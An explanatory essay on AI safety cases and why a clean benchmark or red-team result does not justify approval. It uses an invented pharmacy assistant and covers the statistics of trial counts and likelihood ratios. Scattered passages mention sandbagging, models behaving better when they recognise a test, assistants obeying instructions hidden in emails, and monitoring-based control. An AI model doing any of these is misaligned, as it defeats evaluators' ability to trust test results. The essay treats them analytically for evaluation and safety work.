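# Why a passing benchmark does not justify approval: evidence and safety cases for AI systems

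## Benchmarks, safety cases and approval decisions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which an evaluator runs on a system to get a number. Developers publish benchmark results with most of the models they release. A good result alone does not justify approving a system for use, though it is easy to read it as a verdict on the system. Nuclear power and other industries that run dangerous equipment have long relied on safety cases. In a safety case, a developer sets out the evidence about a system and explains, step by step, why it shows that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A benchmark result can be part of that evidence, but it does not include a claim about use or the reasoning needed to connect the test to such a claim.

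### What a score is a statement about

The items of a benchmark may be exam questions, programming tasks or prompts designed to provoke a bad reply. They stay the same from one system to the next so that scores are comparable. The scoring rule turns each output into a mark. Multiple-choice answers are compared with a key, while free text is often graded by a second language model. A benchmark used for safety decisions usually also has a pass mark, such as refusing 95 per cent of harmful requests or giving no harmful replies. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the test cannot show whether it is right for a particular use.

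*New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two ways to interpret a benchmark score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because a different sample of questions might have produced a different score. NIST analyzed results for 22 language models on three common benchmarks. On one of them, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and two models could differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly across the wider population.

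Equal average scores can also come from different behaviour. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables of data, a model's results on any one question were fairly consistent from run to run, but on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were more likely to switch between right and wrong. The average does not show this difference, which might matter a good deal to someone relying on the system.

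Even generalized accuracy describes performance only on questions similar to the test's, and the messages real users send may not be similar in the relevant way. Bodies that write benchmarking guidance are fairly open about this limit. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, recommends automated benchmarks particularly when time, expertise or money is short, and adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of measurement bodies, issued its own best-practice document in July and left the interpretation of results out of its scope.

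### Claims, linking arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and a linking argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) sets out this structure for software in aircraft and other critical systems. (An assurance case is the same thing, but it can concern security or reliability as well as safety.) A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support, such as that an aircraft component is safe. Evidence is what the developer can show about the system's design, construction or tested behaviour. The linking argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

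One of Rushby's examples shows how much a safety conclusion depends on the argument linking it to the evidence. Suppose an engineer argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. Each of these smaller claims can have excellent evidence behind it, but the conclusion also depends on there being no fourth mode of operation, which testing the first three cannot show. A reviewer can ask about a fourth mode only if the engineer has written the argument down.

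Most traditional certification leaves the safety argument unwritten. The guidelines for software on commercial airliners, known as DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a developer who meets them has produced the required evidence. The committee presumably had reasons for choosing those 71, but the document does not state them explicitly. Rushby accepts that this approach has worked very well for aircraft, where the historical record supports it, but he worries that the record may no longer be relevant for new kinds of system.

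A hazard is a state or behaviour of an AI system that can lead to harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a shorter definition from safety engineering, a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The operating context is the setting for which the developer seeks approval: who the users are, what tools and permissions the system has, how heavily people will use it, and what surrounds it. A behaviour can be a hazard in one context and harmless in another. For example, a model does no damage by making up a plausible order number in a writing exercise.

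For a general-purpose model, the context can be very broad. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use, while a second AI system monitors for misuse and flags it to staff. The safety objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event even if it tried. As evidence they list capability evaluations, but also a report on how the developer identified the risks, consultations with experts on where to set the capability limits, an external team's attempts to break the system, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient. The system is presumed unsafe until someone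 argues convincingly otherwise. A statement that the developer used state-of-the-art tests would not meet the objective, which concerns an outcome rather than a procedure.

### Two notations

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. The more common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is its current definition. Claims appear as rectangles called goals, and evidence as circles called solutions. A parallelogram between a goal and its supporting goals describes the strategy, for example arguing that the developer has eliminated every hazard. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as the standard's own example that all credible hazards have been identified. Goals must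 be written as full sentences and solutions as noun phrases, because a reference to evidence makes no claim.

The other method, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the British firm Adelard. It uses the same elements as GSN, but draws them with different shapes and reverses the arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, with GSN diagrams showing the overall structure and a CAE author expected to explain at length why each step holds. CAE also supplies standard building blocks for single steps, such as splitting a claim by component or by mode of operation, and the conditions under which each split is valid.

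A neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete. SCSC warns that using the notation does not show that the argument in the diagram is true.

### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases started in British nuclear power. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six UK industries, dates the first adoption of safety cases to the 1965 Act. The conditions of nuclear site licences still require them, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

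Early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. According to Rushby, safety cases began to include explicit arguments in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers preparing the British case found no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they began to require an argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Reviewers still had trouble finding the argument. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find it. Kelly later developed GSN in his doctoral thesis.

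Other industries followed, often after an accident or an upheaval. Safety cases became compulsory offshore after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The railways came under safety case regulations in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence added the concept to its procurement standard in 1996. In civil aviation, safety cases are common for ground-based services such as air traffic management, but aircraft certification does not require one.

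Aircraft also have an extremely low accident rate, which should temper enthusiasm for safety cases. Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the change, but this before-and-after figure has no comparison group. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Industries adopted safety cases because stating their reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Sujan and colleagues' review also reports that the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft seriously criticised poor safety case practice, which had encouraged box-ticking. The main reason to require an explicit argument is therefore that other people can challenge it, and the benefit depends on how well they do so.

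Researchers began applying safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. Buhl and colleagues published on the subject that year, as did a group around Joshua Clymer. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI institute (UK AISI), announced a programme of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written versions of the idea into their plans, and acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models.

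Some safety engineers think the AI literature has borrowed too selectively from their field. Feakins and colleagues object that it concentrates on the point of deployment and justifies release by the developer's failure to find problems then. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and that the bird-strike test is one step among many. Their objection applies more strongly to a benchmark result presented without a safety case.

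### What an approver decides

An approver is whoever decides whether a system may be trained further, released or used. It can be a company committee, a regulator or a certifying body. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker then decides whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Regulators in the older industries can withhold permission to operate or withdraw it later.

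Approval applies to a particular system in a particular context, so it may no longer hold if the model, its safeguards or its tools change. Buhl and colleagues account for this in their safety case sketch by allowing for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must prepare a new case.

It also concerns a level of risk that somebody is willing to accept. For airliners, American regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all airplanes of a type. Under British safety law, as Sujan and colleagues explain, practitioners divide risks into the unacceptable, the negligible and a tolerable region in between, where an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle, called "as low as reasonably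 practicable", or ALARP, leaves room for disagreement. British Rail once calculated that fitting automatic train protection across the network would cost far more than it was worth, and the decision not to fit it drew heavy criticism. A test can inform such a judgement, but it cannot determine how much risk is tolerable.

An approver signs a claim that is roughly this: "This version of the system, with these safeguards, serving these users with these tools at this volume, carries no more risk than we are prepared to accept." A benchmark supports the claim that "on these items, under this scoring rule, this system got this score." That claim leaves out the users, the tools, the volume and the acceptable risk. It also describes a test that has already been run, while the approver is making a commitment about future conversations. Getting from the score to the approval takes several further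 steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical example, an online pharmacy wants to release an AI assistant that will answer customers' questions, read the emails they send in, and change their orders. The pharmacy expects it to handle one million conversations a month.

Before release, testers gave the assistant 520 adversarial prompts, which are messages written to provoke a harmful reply, and found no harmful replies. A clean result is a test run in which testers observe no harmful or forbidden output.

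The approver here is the pharmacy's release committee. The operating context is the pharmacy's customers, their emails, the power to change orders and the million conversations a month. The committee must decide whether to approve the assistant based on the clean result.

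## The steps between a passing score and approval

The pharmacy's committee has a test with no failures and a decision to make about a million conversations a month. To get from the test to approval, it has to accept seven things:

1. The score is a correct record of what happened in the test.
2. The harm rate is low on items like those in the test. (The harm rate is the share of uses, or of test trials, in which the system produces a given harm.)
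3. The harm rate is also low in use.
4. This hazard is therefore under control.
5. Every other serious hazard is under control.
6. The remaining risk is acceptable.
7. All of this stays true after release.

Someone who says "it passed, so approve it" may not mean to assert all seven, but the conclusion needs them.

### The seven steps at the pharmacy

Even Step 1 can fail. If a second language model graded the assistant's 520 replies, the testers know only that the grader marked none of them harmful. A grader that is weak on drug interactions could pass a dangerous answer because the answer sounds careful. The pharmacy could ask a pharmacist to re-mark a sample, but there is little settled practice beyond that. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. The NAAIMES best-practice document excludes adversarial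 testing, which is what the pharmacy did. It also excludes the evaluation of agents (systems that act through tools), although many of its practices carry over to them.

The 520 prompts bear most directly on step 2. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together suffice for generalising from test items to similar ones: the items are independent of the model, they are independent samples from a single population, and there are enough of them. If the developers had tuned the assistant on the same 520 prompts, the clean result would mostly show that the tuning had worked. Even with fresh prompts, 520 trials are too few to rule out a harm rate that would matter at the pharmacy's volume.

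For step 3, the committee has to consider who will write to the assistant. Customers may be worried or in a hurry, few will be trying to provoke a bad reply, and some of the text will arrive in emails. The clean result applies to these messages only if there is some reason to think that the 520 prompts represent them.

Even a low harm rate in use would not mean the hazard is under control (step 4). At a million conversations a month, one harmful reply in every 100,000 conversations would mean ten harmful replies a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the replies are and whether anyone catches them. A pharmacist who checks every changed order would stop some mistakes, but not bad advice that a customer follows at home.

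The testers looked only for harmful replies. The assistant could also cancel the wrong order, send medicine to an old address, or obey an instruction hidden in an email. Step 5 covers all of these failures, but the clean result gives no information about them.

Step 6 is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) works through an invented case in which an Ontario law firm considers an assistant that drafts research memos for its lawyers to review. The firm decides to tolerate serious defects in at most 3 per cent of the reviewed memos. It has to justify that figure by the consequences of errors and by comparison with its other options, such as no assistant or one that only suggests searches. The pharmacy has similar options, such as releasing an assistant that answers questions but cannot touch orders.

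Step 7 is a particular problem for companies that build on another company's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier may update the model outside the application owner's control. The pharmacy could then be running a system its testers had never seen. Reynolds suggests making approval conditional on freezing the components, or on retesting after specified kinds of update.

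So the 520 prompts are evidence for step 2 if step 1 holds. With further argument, they could also support steps 3 and 4 for the one hazard they tested, but they don't support steps 5, 6 or 7.

Educational testing has a shorter version of this chain. Michael Kane, a theorist of test validity, divides the reasoning into four inferences, which are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation beyond the test, and decision. The first three correspond roughly to the first three steps here. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on building a price index for AI services, applies Kane's inferences to the benchmark scores behind its index. Six of the nine benchmarks it could check worked differently for models released in different years, which may mean that newer models had already seen the questions. Scoring, the first inference, therefore failed, although extrapolation passed. Kane compares the inferences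 to the spans of a bridge. As Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, a single failing span may invalidate the conclusion even if the others hold, so a committee cannot make up for a bad step by doing very well on another.

### Data, warrant and rebuttal

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the linking argument the warrant in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). His work heavily influenced assurance cases, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), and *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) traces the GSN notation back to Toulmin's work.

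In Toulmin's model, an argument goes from data, the facts it starts with, to a claim. The warrant is the rule that justifies this step, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal describes circumstances in which the claim might fail. Safety cases use a similar idea, the defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim, or the step that supports it, could be wrong.

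At the pharmacy, the data are 520 adversarial prompts and no harmful replies. The claim is that customers will rarely receive a harmful reply. One possible warrant is that the prompts are harder than anything customers will send, so an assistant that handles the prompts safely will also handle customers' messages safely. A comparison with real customer messages could provide backing. One rebuttal is that some dangerous questions are not adversarial. A customer might ask in good faith whether a painkiller is safe and forget to mention the blood thinner she already takes. The adversarial prompts may not include any questions like this.

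Separating the parts makes it easier to locate a disagreement. As *GroundWork* (2026) notes, a critic can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. For example, a committee member could agree that the testers ran the test perfectly and still vote against approval. Toulmin also thought that standards of good argument vary by field, as *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* emphasises. A warrant that is good enough for ranking models in a research paper may not be good enough for releasing one to patients.

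Without a warrant, a true result supports no further conclusion. In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own texts. These results do not show that the reviewed drafts will be sound, because the benchmark did not test searching and the review study counted only invented citations. If the application misses a controlling precedent on 20 per cent of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, one reviewed draft in five will have a serious defect even though both results are true.

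Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that two such tools each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries. The vendors knew what sources their tools used but had no evidence that this would keep hallucinations out of the answers.

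### A worked template: the cyber inability argument

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) try to write down such connections for tests of hacking ability. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Their template sets out an inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm. The template uses CAE notation and numbers every claim.

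The top-level objective (O) is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues leave this outside the template. They assume someone else has decided how much risk is acceptable given the benefits, and they state the threshold in words because they do not believe anyone can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. The next level divides the risk into domains such as cyberattacks (C1.1), weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This assumes that the list has no major gaps and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

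The cyber claim then splits into one claim about conventional attacks (C2.1) and another about novel ones (C2.2). Evaluators may not be able to foresee a novel attack well enough to write a test for it. The argument for C2.2 therefore uses no benchmark scores and relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models (C3.1 onwards), each with an attacker, a method and a target. The template's example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the risk models that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. That reasoning depends on the developer choosing the right risk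 models, which may be difficult when governments keep some methods of attack secret.

The template next replaces each risk model with proxy tasks (C4.1 and C4.2). Testers can run these tasks in practice, and success on them should correlate with success at the real activity. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities, and the other exploiting them. The developer must show that the system does not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher.

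This step needs two further claims. The exercises must predict real attacks well (C5.1), and the threshold must mark a real difference in ability (C5.2). To set the threshold, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices perform without the system. Experiments can measure this, but volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose exercises that the system does badly on.

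The score comes in only after these steps. The developer decides how to run the exercises (C6.1 onwards), for example automatically or with people working alongside the system, and then claims that the system stayed below the threshold in that set-up (C7.1). The evidence for this claim includes the score and perhaps an independent review to rule out mistakes. The developer also has to show adequate elicitation, which is the effort made in testing to bring out what a model can do. Testers may fail to find the right prompts, tools or additional training (C8.1), or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging (C8.2). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that then-current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

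The template fits the seven steps fairly well. The score and the checks on it cover steps 1 and 2, the proxy tasks and thresholds cover step 3, the risk models cover step 4, and the list of risk domains covers step 5. Step 6 is a decision for someone else, and step 7 depends on monitoring and revision. A developer who reports only the score has supplied evidence for only the earliest steps.

Some of the template's claims are assumptions with no supporting evidence. The assumption that all attacks are either conventional or novel is harmless because it is true by definition. But the template also assumes that weak effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of poor elicitation, and that only the choice of tasks and thresholds matters for the proxy tasks. Either assumption could be wrong, just as Rushby's component could turn out to have a fourth mode of operation.

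### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues criticise the claim about novel attacks because it rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument would have to show why monitoring, revision and an emergency plan are enough. It would presumably include a claim that monitoring will detect a new kind of attack before it does serious damage. Goemans and colleagues list a defeater for that claim: harm could occur faster than anyone can detect and respond to it. They add that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They write that a comprehensive safety case should address both points, but the template does not.

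Feakins and colleagues base their larger objection on aircraft, which they say are safe because of engineering decisions, not because test flights avoided crashing. For a model that might help someone make a chemical weapon, they would want the safety case to cover what was in the training data, how later training reduced the danger, and what guardrails remain after release. Somebody also has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

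Goemans and colleagues could reasonably reply that they offered a partial template for one kind of argument and limited it to deployment decisions. They stated that it does not guarantee safety and that a comprehensive case for a frontier model did not seem feasible at the time. An inability argument also depends less on design decisions than other arguments do, because if a model cannot find vulnerabilities, it matters less how its developer built it. This reply answers the complaint that the template covers too little, but it would not help a developer who presented the completed template as a full safety case. The argument about novel attacks would also still be missing.

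The point about engineering decisions also applies to much simpler systems. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering software blocks every dose change until a pharmacist approves it. This block gives the committee a better reason to expect that the assistant will not change a dose on its own than a few thousand more test prompts without a failure would.

### What a score adds to different safety arguments

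In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expect developers to rely on inability first and move through the others in that order as AI systems become more powerful.

A score contributes most clearly to an inability argument, but even there it supplies only part of the support. The standard version in Clymer and colleagues has six premises. First, a red team, a group that looks for ways to make the system cause harm, has identified strategies for doing so. Second, the red team has designed proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. Third, the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on examples). Fourth, fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. Fifth, the system will remain incapable throughout deployment.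 Sixth, the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users would be. A test score directly supports only the third premise, and the other five need separate support.

A control argument is that safeguards, such as monitoring or limited permissions, prevent the system from causing harm, even if it might be able to do so without them. A score is useful here if the test included those safeguards and the testers tried seriously to get past them. A benchmark run on the model alone doesn't show whether the monitoring works, but it can show how capable the model is, and so how strong the safeguards need to be.

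The pharmacy's clean result is part of a trustworthiness argument, which is an argument that the assistant will not write harmful advice even though it plainly can. Clymer and colleagues give this argument two main premises, that reliable evaluations have found good behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and that the good behaviour will continue during deployment. A score can support the first premise if the test is varied enough. The second is harder to support because some inputs may be too rare to appear in a test but common enough to turn up in use, and users may collectively put far more effort than the testers did into finding ways around the rules.

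A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Benchmarks could test such an adviser on questions whose answers people already know, but the argument also requires a reason to trust the adviser when people do not know the answer.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are good at refuting safety claims, because refuting a claim needs much less supporting argument than confirming one. If one of the 520 prompts had led the assistant to recommend a fatal dose, the committee would know that the assistant can do this and would only have to ask whether a customer might send a similar prompt.

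Reynolds illustrates the difference with made-up results for a law firm. The firm tests its assistant on 200 requests of each type and has lawyers review the memos. On questions about reasonable notice of dismissal, 18 of the 200 final memos have serious defects. Even a cautious lower estimate of the defect rate is 5.9 per cent, well above the firm's 3 per cent limit, so the firm can reject this use. On questions about termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results, only 2 of the 200 final memos are defective. But the cautious upper estimate is 3.11 per cent, just above the limit, so the firm still lacks the support it needs for approval.

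Benchmarks can also compare systems or versions of the same system. Good evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set using the original method. Models scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Others have found stable rankings across different image datasets. If that pattern holds for safety tests, which is not certain, the pharmacy could use its prompts to choose the better of two versions without knowing whether either is safe enough. Reynolds similarly suggests that a benchmark may be useful for choosing which systems to test further.

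Running the same items after every update can catch regressions, which are failures on things that used to work. To catch them, the pharmacy should keep the result for each prompt as well as the average. Reynolds cites data from tests that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Improvements on some questions had hidden losses on others. A failure that predates the update will not show up as a change, however serious it is.

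A benchmark can also trigger more demanding tests or safeguards. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) explains one such arrangement. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability needed specific safeguards, and early-warning tests were supposed to be triggered before that point. Once they were, Anthropic could deploy the model only if it met the safeguards, which might include making a safety case. A false alarm creates some extra work, but a missed warning is more serious because the developer proceeds without the additional safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that if the tests aren't triggered, that is essentially an argument that the model lacks the relevant capability. This argument depends on the same premises as any other inability argument, including good proxy tasks and adequate elicitation, even if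 nobody has written them down.

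## What a clean result shows about the harm rate

The pharmacy's testers ran 520 adversarial prompts and saw no harmful replies. Suppose the grader marked every reply correctly and the prompts were sampled independently from one large population of similar prompts. We can then calculate how high the harm rate on such prompts could be without making a clean run surprising.

### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate, the probability that a prompt draws a harmful reply. The chance that one prompt passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. If the assistant failed on 1 prompt in 100, it would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 it would pass them all 59 per cent of the time, and at 1 in 10,000, 95 per cent of the time.

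Statisticians usually reject any harm rate that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they do not reject, p, solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of prompts. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58 per cent, and the exact solution is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174.

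At a million conversations a month, a harm rate of 0.57 per cent would mean about 5,700 harmful conversations. The clean result does not rule out that many, but it does not predict them either, and the true number could be zero. The result also does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this assistant's rate lies below the bound, because that probability would depend in part on what the committee had reason to believe before the test.

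To show a harm rate below 1 in 100,000, the committee would need about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000. If the grader catches only half of the harmful replies, the upper bound on the harm rate from 520 clean marks doubles to about 1.15 per cent.

### From a bound to a decision

The committee cannot tell from an upper bound whether it has enough evidence to approve. Kaur (2026) addresses this with a likelihood ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. The ratio is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

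To calculate the likelihood ratio, the committee has to choose two harm rates, an unacceptable one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p_u)^n at the first rate and (1 − p_s)^n at the second, so the ratio is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable and 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. With 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77. If the committee began with a 50 per cent probability that the assistant is unsafe, a perfect score would lower it only to about 44 per cent.

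How low the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on L, the number of times worse a wrong approval is than a needless delay. Approval is worthwhile when L times the probability that the system is unsafe is no greater than the probability that it is safe. The odds of "unsafe" to "safe" must therefore be no higher than 1/L. The test result multiplies the committee's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than 1/(L × prior odds). If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the threshold is 0.01.

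Writing τ for the threshold, the number of clean trials required is

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)],

which for small rates is roughly −ln τ / (p_u − p_s). With τ at 0.01 and the acceptable rate again half the unacceptable one, Kaur gets 915 prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The pharmacy's 520 prompts miss even the first of these.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the prior odds. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a committee that considered the assistant ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe would need 4,602 prompts. With prior odds of a hundred to one, it would need no test at all under the formula. Kaur therefore wants developers to publish their prior odds and loss ratio along with the result. Fixing both before anyone sees the score would also help, because a committee eager to release the assistant could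 otherwise choose a prior that makes the test sufficient.

The committee also needs more clean prompts when the two harm rates are closer together. Comparing 1 in 1,000 with a system that never fails takes 4,603 clean prompts, about half as many as comparing it with 1 in 2,000. If the acceptable rate were only 10 per cent below the unacceptable one, the committee would need about 46,000.

### Common harms and rare harms

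A harm that is half as common requires twice as many trials. The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for clean, independent prompts, with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable rate shown.

| What the clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Halves the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leaves a system at this rate less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
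| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean result is fairly encouraging for common harms. If the committee is worried about a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on the 520 prompts cuts the odds of that rate about fourteenfold. Kaur argues that critics go too far when they dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports that view for harms this frequent.

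For rare harms, the number of trials needed becomes impractically large. Kaur takes 100,000 approximately independent trials as the most that anyone can feasibly run. At that limit, a clean result can cut the odds a hundredfold only if the unacceptable rate is above roughly 1 in 11,000. If the rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result cannot even halve them. The limit is an assumption about budgets, and a developer could have a language model write a million prompts cheaply. It would be harder to ensure that those prompts are not variations on a few thousand, and to grade the replies with an error rate well below the harm rate in question.

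Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which is stronger evidence of danger than the clean result's 0.77 is of safety. The failure provides 0.625 bits of evidence and the clean result 0.375, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For unacceptable rates above about 1 in 750, the clean result is the stronger evidence.

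If an unsafe assistant's harm rate is 1 in 100, it would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a safe one between two and three times. One failure is therefore evidence that the assistant is the safer kind, and a clean result is stronger evidence. But when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, one failure is evidence that the assistant is unsafe, though weaker than the evidence a clean result gives that it is safe. At 1 in 500, for example, a clean run is 0.59 times as likely from an unsafe assistant as from a safe one, and one failure is 1.19 times as likely.

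A failure also shows that the assistant can produce the harmful reply, which no clean run can rule out. If testers reproduce the reply with a procedure that gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the odds that the assistant is capable of it increase by a factor of 20. A clean run barely changes those odds when the reply is rare.

### Sharper tests instead of longer ones

A test can also provide stronger evidence without being longer. The likelihood ratio depends on how much the test's results differ between unsafe and safe systems, and skilled testers may distinguish the two much better than a fixed list of prompts does.

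Suppose a red-team campaign would find a harmful reply in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a safe system may still occasionally produce a harmful reply. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe. A fixed benchmark comparing harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same amount of evidence. Three independent campaigns that all find nothing would give a likelihood ratio of 1/729, well below the threshold of 0.01.

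A high success rate against unsafe systems does not by itself make a clean result strong evidence of safety. If the campaign found harm in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 85 per cent of safe ones, five clean campaigns would give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean run of the sharper campaign. If the rates were equal, a clean campaign would give no evidence. Red-teaming reports often give only an attack success rate, so readers cannot tell which of these cases applies.

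An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and without the notes from the first campaign. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count each message as a trial.

To find out how well a campaign detects unsafe systems, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the fault. The pharmacy could make copies of its assistant with the drug-interaction warnings removed and see how many the red team catches. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report the detection rates.

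The 90 and 10 per cent figures are illustrative, and measuring the rates for a real procedure would take some work. If a red team caught nine faulty copies out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 56 per cent, and each clean campaign would then provide about one bit of evidence instead of three. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because testers need a system they already know is acceptable.

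The pharmacy could also change the scoring rule to count every reply that omits a needed warning, not only replies that could injure someone. Such omissions are presumably more common, so a test of practical size could measure their rate. But the result would be about omitted warnings, so the committee would need another argument to connect it to injuries.

### Similar prompts count for less

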